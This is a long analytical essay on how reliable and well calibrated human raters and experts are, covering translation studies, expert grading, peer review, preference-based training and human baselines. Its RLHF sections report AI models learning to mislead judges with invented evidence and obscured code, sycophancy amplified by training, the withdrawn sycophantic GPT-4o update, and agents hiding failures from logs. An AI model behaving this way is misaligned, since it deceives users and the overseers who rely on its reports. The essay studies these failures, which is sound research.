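In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also from 2018, Antonio Toral and colleagues reported two more problems. Part of the Chinese test material was itself translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and they better distinguished human from machine translations. Here, higher agreement went with better judgment, but the researchers could tell only because they knew which translations came from people.

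In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators read whole documents and marked the type and severity of each error instead of giving an overall score. Their rankings of leading systems from a 2020 contest were very different from those of the contest's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred the human translations. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

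Translation systems have improved greatly since then, so these studies are not evidence against today's models. The annual WMT machine translation contest has also changed its methods. In 2025 its organisers used professional annotators, whole documents and deliberately difficult texts, and their report is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Whether AI now translates as well as people depends on the languages, the difficulty of the text and who judges it.

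The original crowd workers were not necessarily overconfident. They answered a question about one sentence and may have known that they were unsure. Researchers then combined those answers and drew the stronger conclusion about parity.

### Experts grading current AI work

Evaluators now often hire specialists from the start. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test with tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or redesigning a factory layout. For 220 of the tasks, people who worked in the relevant occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the study is now of interest mainly for its graders.

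Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time, by a measure that gives partial credit for ties:

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

H₁ and H₂ are the two graders' verdicts, with 1 for the AI's work, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement would be 50% if both graders flipped coins, and about 56% if both picked at random among the three verdicts. Experienced professionals who spent an hour on a comparison reached 71%, which is well above chance, but they still differed often. If one piece of work was always better and the graders' errors were unrelated, 71% agreement would mean that each grader picked the better one about 82% of the time.

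That calculation probably makes the graders look better than they are, because they may share preferences that have little to do with usefulness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on the look of documents and slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Both matter in professional work, but a tidy layout is easier to notice than a wrong number. The graders may also have recognised some of the AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that xAI's Grok sometimes named itself.

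Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models get closer to professional quality, the experts' verdicts become less consistent and could become less reliable.

The standard that graders apply also matters. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI's work on freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web design, with a paid professional's work and judge whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a much newer model than any in the GDPval study, compared with 2.5% for the best AI at the index's release. The projects differ from OpenAI's tasks, so the gap between 15.8% and GDPval's 47.6% does not prove that one group of graders was stricter.

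Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models on its own staff's work. Its October 2026 test covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric's points on average. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including two newer leaders, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

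In that November test, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% under hand grading and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of automated benchmarks. A model can earn most of the points on every task and still fail them all, because a report with good charts but a wrong main finding is not usable. The test's weakness is its small scale. Epoch's staff know exactly what they want from their own work, but another employer might weigh the same faults differently.

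### When experts state their confidence

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is one of the few studies that recorded raters' confidence and checked whether it was informative. It examines whether AI can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and rated their confidence in their feedback as weak, medium or strong. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores.

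Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others who had rated the same proposals but had not joined that discussion. The table shows how often they agreed, with the number of comparisons in brackets. Guessing would produce agreement about 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
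|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Before discussion, researchers' strong preferences were hardly more informative than their weak ones. Afterwards, the strong preferences were clearly more informative, although they made up less than a fifth of the total. Overall agreement did not rise, so the discussion seems to have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their views deserved confidence. The rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance, because both figures rest on fewer than 80 comparisons, many involving the same people.

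These results measure resolution, using agreement as a proxy for accuracy. They cannot show how overconfident the researchers were, because nobody asked them what probability they meant by "strong". A researcher who meant a 90% chance that others would agree would have been overconfident, but one who meant 65% would not.

Transcripts of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. About a third of the disagreements arose because a researcher misread a proposal, found it confusing or did not know about earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. More careful reading would fix the first kind, but experts can have the second kind of disagreement without either making an identifiable mistake.

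The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and had placed the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher about which proposal was better 77% of the time. The figure would be much lower for pairs without such a clear favourite. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice as the researcher 60% of the time, and the other models scored close to chance.

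The human lead is probably real, but with 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The researchers who set the labels and those whose answers matched them came from the same two organisations, so they may share tastes that a model has no access to. A low score therefore shows that a model's judgements differ from these experts', but not necessarily that it judges research badly.

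### Errors that experts miss

Experts' agreement with each other doesn't show which errors they have all missed. To measure that, researchers need to know where the errors are, and they can do this by planting them. Medical journals have done so in controlled trials of their own peer reviewers.

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' identities from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, did not raise that average.

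Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers, published in 2008 as *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They put nine major errors into each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect.

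Even several reviewers together can miss many major errors. If each reviewer finds 29% of them, and every error is equally easy to find, three independent reviewers would together find about 64%. The true figure would be lower because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In Schroter's trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted that the study assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. An approving review can therefore mean that a paper is sound or that the reviewer missed something, and the reviewer may not know which.

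Both trials counted the errors that reviewers reported but did not measure how many the reviewers thought they had missed. They are therefore evidence that reviewers miss errors, not that they are overconfident. A reviewer who found three problems and warned that there were probably six more would have been well calibrated. The papers were also deliberately flawed, and reviewers who normally see better ones had some reason to expect fewer faults.

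Mathematics offers a test with real errors instead of planted ones. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math completed a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff rewrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

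Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of the problems as minor, such as typos, table errors and omitted conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy enough to need resolving. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification of finite simple groups relies on. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to a key claim in a 1986 proof. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) says that the theorem is still true, even though the old proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the new proof takes a different route.

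Thirty-four noteworthy problems in 15,000 pages is about one in every 440 pages. The case shows that a false step in an important proof could go unnoticed by experts for 40 years. But the rate doesn't measure how often mathematicians miss errors, because nobody knows how many their colleagues caught and corrected before and after publication. Mathematicians had also announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but according to Huxiu a gap remained until a 1,221-page paper filled it in 2004.

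The classification of finite simple groups is not a clear case of expert overconfidence. Mathematicians who believed the theorem were right, and no one recorded how sure they were of each of the 500 articles. A specialist could reasonably have been confident in the final list of groups while expecting mistakes somewhere in the proof.

Expertise helps people find errors. Professional translators noticed errors that crowd workers missed, and mathematicians read arguments that few other people could follow. Knowing how many errors remain is a separate problem, because reviewers remember the errors they catch and usually never learn about the ones they miss. Similarly, the overconfident teachers had plenty of practice reading essays but had rarely found out who wrote them.

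Two experts can sometimes estimate how many errors they have missed by comparing their lists. If each finds three errors and only one appears on both lists, a standard calculation puts the total at 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. They have found five between them, so about four remain. But the calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If both experts notice the same obvious errors and overlook the same subtle ones, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If their lists matched exactly, the estimate would be zero missed errors, even if both had missed the most important one.

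## What rater errors do to preference-based training

Wrong ratings in an evaluation produce a misleading score. In training, they can also change the model, because developers use ratings to decide which replies it should give more often.

### From choices to a trained model

In preference-based training, people choose between replies, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and they then train the AI towards high scores.

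Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the replies, and r is the score. If both replies have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. A reply that leads by 1 point should win 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points should win 95%. The formula also works in reverse. If raters choose one reply 80% of the time, its lead should be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4 points.

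In the last step, developers reward high scores but penalise the AI for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal outcome as

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β sets how strongly training pushes towards the reward. With β = 1, a lead of 1 point makes a reply 2.7 times as likely as before, relative to its rival. With β = 3, it becomes 20 times as likely. A simpler method, called best-of-N, leaves the AI unchanged. It generates N replies and delivers the one with the highest score.

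None of these formulas includes a term for whether a reply is true. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people give these ratings under time pressure and may reward a confident reply even when it is wrong.

### Where confidence comes in

The simplest form of preference-based training records only which reply a rater chose, not how confident the rater was. If many people judged every pair, their doubts would show up as split votes. But Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the standard method assumes one rating per pair is enough. Extra ratings may not solve the problem. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the favoured reply higher by a similar margin whether raters had agreed or disagreed about it, even after training on every rater's label.

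Some developers ask raters how much better the chosen reply is. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 project used the answer to multiply the reward model's penalty for a wrong prediction by 1, 2 or 3. Suppose the reward model favours one reply by 3 points, but a rater chose the other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives a penalty of 3.0 under the ordinary method and 9.1 if the rater called the chosen reply much better.

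This gives bold raters more influence. If one rater calls every preference strong and another calls every preference slight, the first has three times the weight, whichever is more accurate. The method helps if strong preferences are more often right. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that they are, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the method because it had worked better than the alternatives. But in Baig and colleagues' study of AI safety proposals, experts' strong preferences were hardly more informative than their weak ones until the experts had discussed them.

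*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises such weights as arbitrary and describes a scheme that converts preference strength into an assumed probability, such as 95% for the strongest preferences. If raters are overconfident and their strongest preferences are right only 75% of the time, the reward model should learn a lead of 1.1 points, but with the assumed 95% it learns a lead of 2.9.

Raters' uncertainty can also go unrecorded because the form has no "can't tell" option. Suppose 50% of raters prefer reply A, 10% prefer B and 40% see no difference. If the undecided raters have to choose and pick at random, the dataset records 70% for A and 30% for B. Raters with a preference favored A five to one, but the dataset shows little more than two to one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that reward models trained on such data misjudge how strong preferences are. The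 undecided raters were not overconfident, since they knew they couldn't tell.

Developers' confidence in their raters affects how much they check the ratings. If each rater picks the better reply 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three will pick it about 90% of the time. Three ratings cost three times as much as one, and a developer who already believes single ratings are 95% accurate has little reason to pay for the extra two.

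Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak substitute for a second opinion. Wu had 50 online workers compare 20 pairs of replies each and justify some of their choices. For four pairs, the justification page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Workers failed to report the swap in 91% of cases, and one praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate". The page showed only one reply, so workers could not compare the two again, and 40% of workers showed some sign of having noticed a swap. Missing a swap also doesn't mean that the original choice was wrong. But a rater's explanation doesn't confirm a choice if the rater could also write a plausible reason for the opposite one.

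Errors can also go unnoticed because people trust published datasets. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose ratings came from an AI model. Correcting the bug changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose raters press the wrong button in a random fraction e of comparisons. If they meant to choose a reply with probability q, the dataset records it with probability

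q′ = q + e(1 − 2q)

If raters prefer a reply 80% of the time (q = 0.8) but press the wrong button 20% of the time (e = 0.2), the reply wins 68% of the recorded comparisons (q′ = 0.68). Its lead in the reward model falls from 1.4 points to 0.75. As long as raters press the wrong button less than half the time, the better-liked reply stays ahead, and collecting more ratings makes the ranking more reliable.

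Collecting more ratings doesn't correct an error that raters share. Suppose raters who checked the facts would choose the accurate reply 55% of the time, but an assured tone switches 10% of all choices from the accurate reply to the inaccurate one. Raters would then choose the accurate reply 45% of the time, and another ten thousand ratings would give about the same result.

Wu tested random errors by reversing some of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 pairs. When 10% were reversed, a small reward model became only 0.9 points less accurate at predicting the choices in a separate test set. The preferred reply's average lead in score fell more sharply, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed, or 33% for a larger reward model. Random errors therefore largely average out in the ranking, but they weaken the reward signal, which developers could miss if they checked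 only accuracy.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing 30% of the labels at random changed the small reward model's preference on 20% of the test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the clearest preferences changed 23%, but reversing the 30% that were the closest calls changed 40%. Raters are most likely to make mistakes on close calls, but they would normally get about half of them right by guessing, so reversing all of them resembles a shared error more than indecision.

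Training can amplify a mild preference that raters share. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 20% of the time. If raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons, agreeing replies score 0.4 points higher. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, Shapira and colleagues' formula gives the following results.

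| Strength of training | Model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 20% |
| β = 5 | 65% |
| β = 10 | 94% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. If the original model agreed only 0.1% of the time, training with β = 5 would raise that to just 0.8%, because there would be little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models with prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies for each prompt. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correction had the higher score on the rest. Optimising for these scores, by choosing the highest-scoring of several replies, made agreement more common where it scored higher and less common elsewhere.

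### Approval without better answers

A developer who asks people whether answers are correct sees only how often they approve. Let p be the share of answers that are truly correct. If judges have sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the correct answers they approve contribute p·s to the total and the wrong ones contribute (1 − p)·f. The approval rate is therefore

A = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The example in the table assumes that half the answers are correct both before and after training, and that judges approve 80% of the correct ones. The two values of f come from an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

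| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (p) | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers approved (s) | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers approved (f) | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Approval rate (A) | 63% | 75% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 63% | 53% |
| Judges' accuracy | 67% | 55% |

Approval rises by 12 points although the answers are no better. A developer who assumed the judges' errors had stayed the same would conclude that correctness had risen from 50% to about 85%.

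By the formula, training on approval initially rewards getting wrong answers approved more than getting answers right. Making one more answer in a hundred correct raises approval by s − f, or 0.33 points, while getting judges to approve one more of every hundred wrong answers raises it by 1 − p, or 0.5 points. Once f has reached 70.2%, another point of correctness adds only 0.1 points of approval, because judges now approve right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. What a model learns will also depend on how hard each change is to learn.

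### An experiment with real judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people, using two tasks of 250 questions each. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Judges did not know whether a reply came from the model before or after training.

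The researchers trained small models with about 7 billion parameters. For question answering, they used two reward models. The specific reward model was fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one to users' votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests.

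| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness did not improve much in any of the three cases, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Judges who saw answers from the model trained on the specific reward were less accurate than random guessing.

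The judges used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the judges in each comparison, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. In question answering, the original model's arguments sometimes supported one answer before it chose the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and used invented or selected evidence that looked convincing. In programming, the trained model wrote more tangled code. Judges who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which it often passed. One program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's.

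Judges rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After the model was trained, they approved more wrong answers to the story questions with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase in wrong approvals was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students judging the programs knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

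Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as true probabilities, because they designed the payments to discourage judges from answering "unsure". The distortion could be large for the programming questions, where a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at moderate confidence, and a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. "Unsure" always earned $2. A student who had no idea could therefore expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming moderate confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". For the story questions, a correct verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so judges had no financial reason to prefer 100% to 75%.

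Judges worked under the same payment scheme before and after training, so the change in their confidence is more informative than its level. But the published confidence results cover only wrong outputs. Judges may also have become more confident in correct ones, so the results cannot show whether training made their confidence better or worse at distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones.

### A dispute about the training

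Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025) that bugs may explain much of the effect. The training software had cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to their first few hundred. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86–89% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually had to guess.

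The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without access to the story, they could reward plausibility but could not check the argument against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the general-reward setting by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. The original training had left accuracy at about 50%, but the repaired version raised it to more than 70%. The reward hacking, in which the score had risen while accuracy fell, disappeared.

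In a further test, Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. Missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the hacking depended on something else in the original setup. This was either the older model or its instructions, and the researchers did not test which.

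Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how judges would have responded to the repaired model. A model that is right 70% of the time could still have become more persuasive in the 30% of cases where it is wrong. They did not repair the setting with the specific reward or the programming task. They found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of programs, which could have encouraged dense code. But they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

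Wen and colleagues respond that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. People with little time cannot check every answer against a long document, and a reward model without the document imitates that weakness. They add that training software often shortens texts and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They still regard the deception as unintended because they had not instructed or rewarded the models to deceive people, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

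The defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the model being trained. Raters do skip long documents, but a chatbot answering questions about a document normally receives all of it. The human results are still good evidence that people can become worse judges when a model's errors become more persuasive, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training would make a model this misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

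### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

The best-known case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI started releasing the update on April 24, 2025 and began to withdraw it four days later because its responses were too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

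The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change, so it is unknown how much the user feedback contributed.

User feedback and paid annotation can go wrong in different ways. ChatGPT users choose whether to give feedback, usually see a single reply, and may be judging advice about their own lives. Paid raters can follow written instructions, compare replies and have their work checked. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that rewards favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer replies that share it. If they are right, paid raters who judge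 their own conversations would introduce the same bias, and having someone else rate the replies would reduce it.

Users who pressed thumbs-up may have been right about what they liked, but the button records only their first reaction. A user can enjoy a flattering reply and regret following its advice a month later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

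Overconfidence may have played a larger part in the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy before release. It gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call". User approval had also helped to train the model, so it was less independent as evidence for the release than it appeared. OpenAI did not say how confident its staff were, so overconfidence is only one interpretation. A company that saw a 20% risk of a problem and knew it could withdraw the update within a day might have made the same choice without being overconfident.

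### Judges who see only part of the work

A careful judge sometimes approves bad work because the evidence of its flaws is hidden. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands but show its user only a short summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the judge knows that some events are hidden, estimates what probably happened and prefers the work with the higher expected value.

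In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose the judge values an untouched system at 0, a failed installation with a visible error at −10, and a failed one with a hidden error at −14. If the log doesn't mention the installation, either the assistant never tried or it hid a failure. A judge who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 30% will value the silent log at

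0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−14) = −4.2

This is better than −10, so the judge prefers silence to an honest error message, and training teaches the assistant to hide its failures. The judge would prefer the error message only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 10/14, or about 71%.

Lang and colleagues proved a more general result. Let J be the true average value of the assistant's work and J_obs its average value in the judge's eyes. The difference between them is

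J_obs − J = (average overestimation) − (average underestimation)

Training on the judge's choices maximises J_obs, which measures how good the assistant looks to the judge, rather than J, which measures how good it is. If no assistant maximises both, switching from the best assistant to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J. The difference J_obs − J then grows, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the fall in underestimation overjustification when the assistant sacrifices real value to make its good work visible.

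Judges who are too suspicious cause overjustification. If a judge assumes that a log with no output means the assistant skipped work, the assistant learns to print long reports that the judge would rather not read. Telling judges to distrust everything they cannot see therefore encourages overjustification.

The judge in the first example can be well calibrated at the start. If 30% of the original assistant's silent logs hide a failure, the judge's 30% estimate is correct. After training, the assistant tries every installation and hides every failure, so a silent log always means a failure. The judge still reasons the same way, but the 30% estimate is now far too low.

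Lang and colleagues show that the gap between J_obs and J would disappear if the judge knew the assistant's current behaviour exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, which they consider unrealistic. A developer could instead delay the verdict until more of the outcome is visible. *RLHS* (2026) simulates the consequences of a reply before collecting feedback on it, and reports substantially better alignment than ordinary RLHF in experiments and human evaluations.

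### How much of the harm needs overconfidence

Inaccurate raters can cause most of these problems without being overconfident. Neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor the approval formula includes a term for confidence. Random mistakes do limited damage, but a mistake that raters share and a model can exploit is enough to push training in the wrong direction.

Overconfidence adds to the harm when someone would otherwise have acted on their doubts, for example by answering "can't tell" or delaying a release.

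Wen and colleagues' question-answering results suggest that this could matter. Suppose half the answers were correct, which is close to the accuracy Chandna and colleagues report for the original setup with the general reward. Even if the judges had approved every correct answer, at most 68% of their approvals could have been right before training and 59% afterwards. But approval required a stated confidence of at least 75%, so the judges' average stated confidence in their approvals would have been at least 7 points too high before training and 16 points afterwards. The payments discouraged "unsure", so the judges may have felt less certain than they said.

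Calibrated judges in the same position would have answered "unsure" much more often. They would have approved fewer wrong answers, but also many fewer correct ones. If they could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all, answering "unsure" would have kept them from rewarding persuasive errors, but it would also have left the model with nothing to learn from. To teach the model to be correct, the judges would have needed more time, more knowledge or better evidence.

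These estimates can't show exactly how much of the harm comes from overconfidence. To measure that, a study would have to change raters' confidence while keeping their accuracy the same, then train models on both sets of ratings, and none of these studies did.

### Rewards that a computer can check

Developers can avoid raters when a computer can check the answer. They can run a program against a set of tests, or use software to verify each step of a mathematical proof. Rewards based on such checks have become a standard way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

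As a comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness, rewarding programs only if they passed every test in the benchmark. Correctness improved, and the models misled judges much less than after training on the imperfect rewards. Judges also became better calibrated about programs. On the story questions, they often answered "unsure" because training had rewarded the right choice but had not improved the explanation.

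Automatic checks can also reward bad answers. The programming reward that led to misleading code was automatic, but it was weak because it ran only the two easiest tests. Shapira and colleagues point out that if an automatic reward favours bad answers, someone has specified it badly. Developers can be overconfident about their tests too, but adding missing tests is easier than correcting a bias that thousands of raters share.

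No published figure seems to exist for how far automatic checks had replaced human ratings by 2026. They have clearly reduced the need for raters in mathematics and programming, but they cannot prove that a condolence letter is tactful. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a mixture of rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

Developers can also replace human judges with an AI model, but the model is fallible too. Wu asked 15 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to choose between two replies and then told them that the other reply was much better. Among the 13 models with valid results, the median model switched to the other reply 91% of the time.

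## Human baselines in capability evaluations

To say that an AI has reached human level on a task, evaluators first have to determine what that level is. They do this in three ways. They can measure a human baseline by scoring people on the task. They can have experts write the answer key, so that a perfect score means agreeing with those experts. Or they can ask someone to estimate what people could do, such as how long a programming job would take without AI.

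Overconfidence can distort comparisons between humans and AI. A test-taker who feels sure too early stops checking and scores lower, which makes the AI look better. A question writer who is sure of a mistaken answer puts it in the key, and an AI that answers correctly loses the point. Estimates of human performance can be too high or too low, and nobody discovers the error unless someone later measures that performance.

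### People who take the test

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) applies a checklist to 115 human baselines from studies of AI models, covering how researchers design, carry out and report them. Developers often claim "super-human" performance, but the paper argues that most baseline methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support such claims. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) lists the main pitfalls from that review: small or convenience samples, different test sets for people and models, and missing uncertainty estimates.

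An average score from only a few experts is an imprecise human baseline. Suppose five virologists average 62% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average for virologists like them could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 81%, so a model that scores 70% may be better or worse than the typical virologist. With fifty virologists, the range shrinks to about 58–66%. A developer who reports only "experts 62%, model 70%" sounds equally sure in both cases. Testing more people doesn't help if they all come from one laboratory, because they may share the same training and gaps in knowledge.

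McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. For a human baseline, the STREAM standard asks three things:

- how many people took part, what qualified them and how the researchers recruited them
- how they scored, with a measure of uncertainty, and how their test differed from the AI's
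- how much time, which resources and what incentives they had

People, like models, can score below their ability. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated sample may produce an artificially low baseline, which would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Someone who earns a flat fee loses nothing by giving a wrong answer, so she has little reason to check it even when she has doubts. A bonus for right answers gives her a reason to check, though a weaker one if she is overconfident.

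Under STREAM, developers who run a test without a human baseline should explain why they left it out and offer another reference point, such as risk thresholds from a panel of specialists. The substitute is then an estimate rather than a measurement. A report's score also depends only on what the developer discloses, so a report could earn full marks for honestly describing a weak baseline.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original report showed steady progress, but not that the model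 had reached expert level.

Their corrected chart also has a weakness, which they point out. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, the model had to pick one right option, while the experts had the harder task of identifying every right option. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, although the two used slightly different questions. A model could therefore appear to lead the experts by several points only because it took an easier test.

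### Which people count as human level

Even with a larger sample, researchers have to decide who should be in it. The dispute over machine translation was partly about whether to use crowd workers or professionals as judges, and GDPval compared AI with people who worked in the relevant occupation. Two proposals from 2026 would use the general population instead.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The adults would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Evaluators would then report what share of the sample the AI outperforms in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition.

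Comparing a system with the general adult population works well for abilities that most adults have. For specialist skills it sets a low standard, because a system could translate Chinese better than 99% of adults and still be worse than every professional translator. Burnell and colleagues accept that profiles based on such comparisons are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

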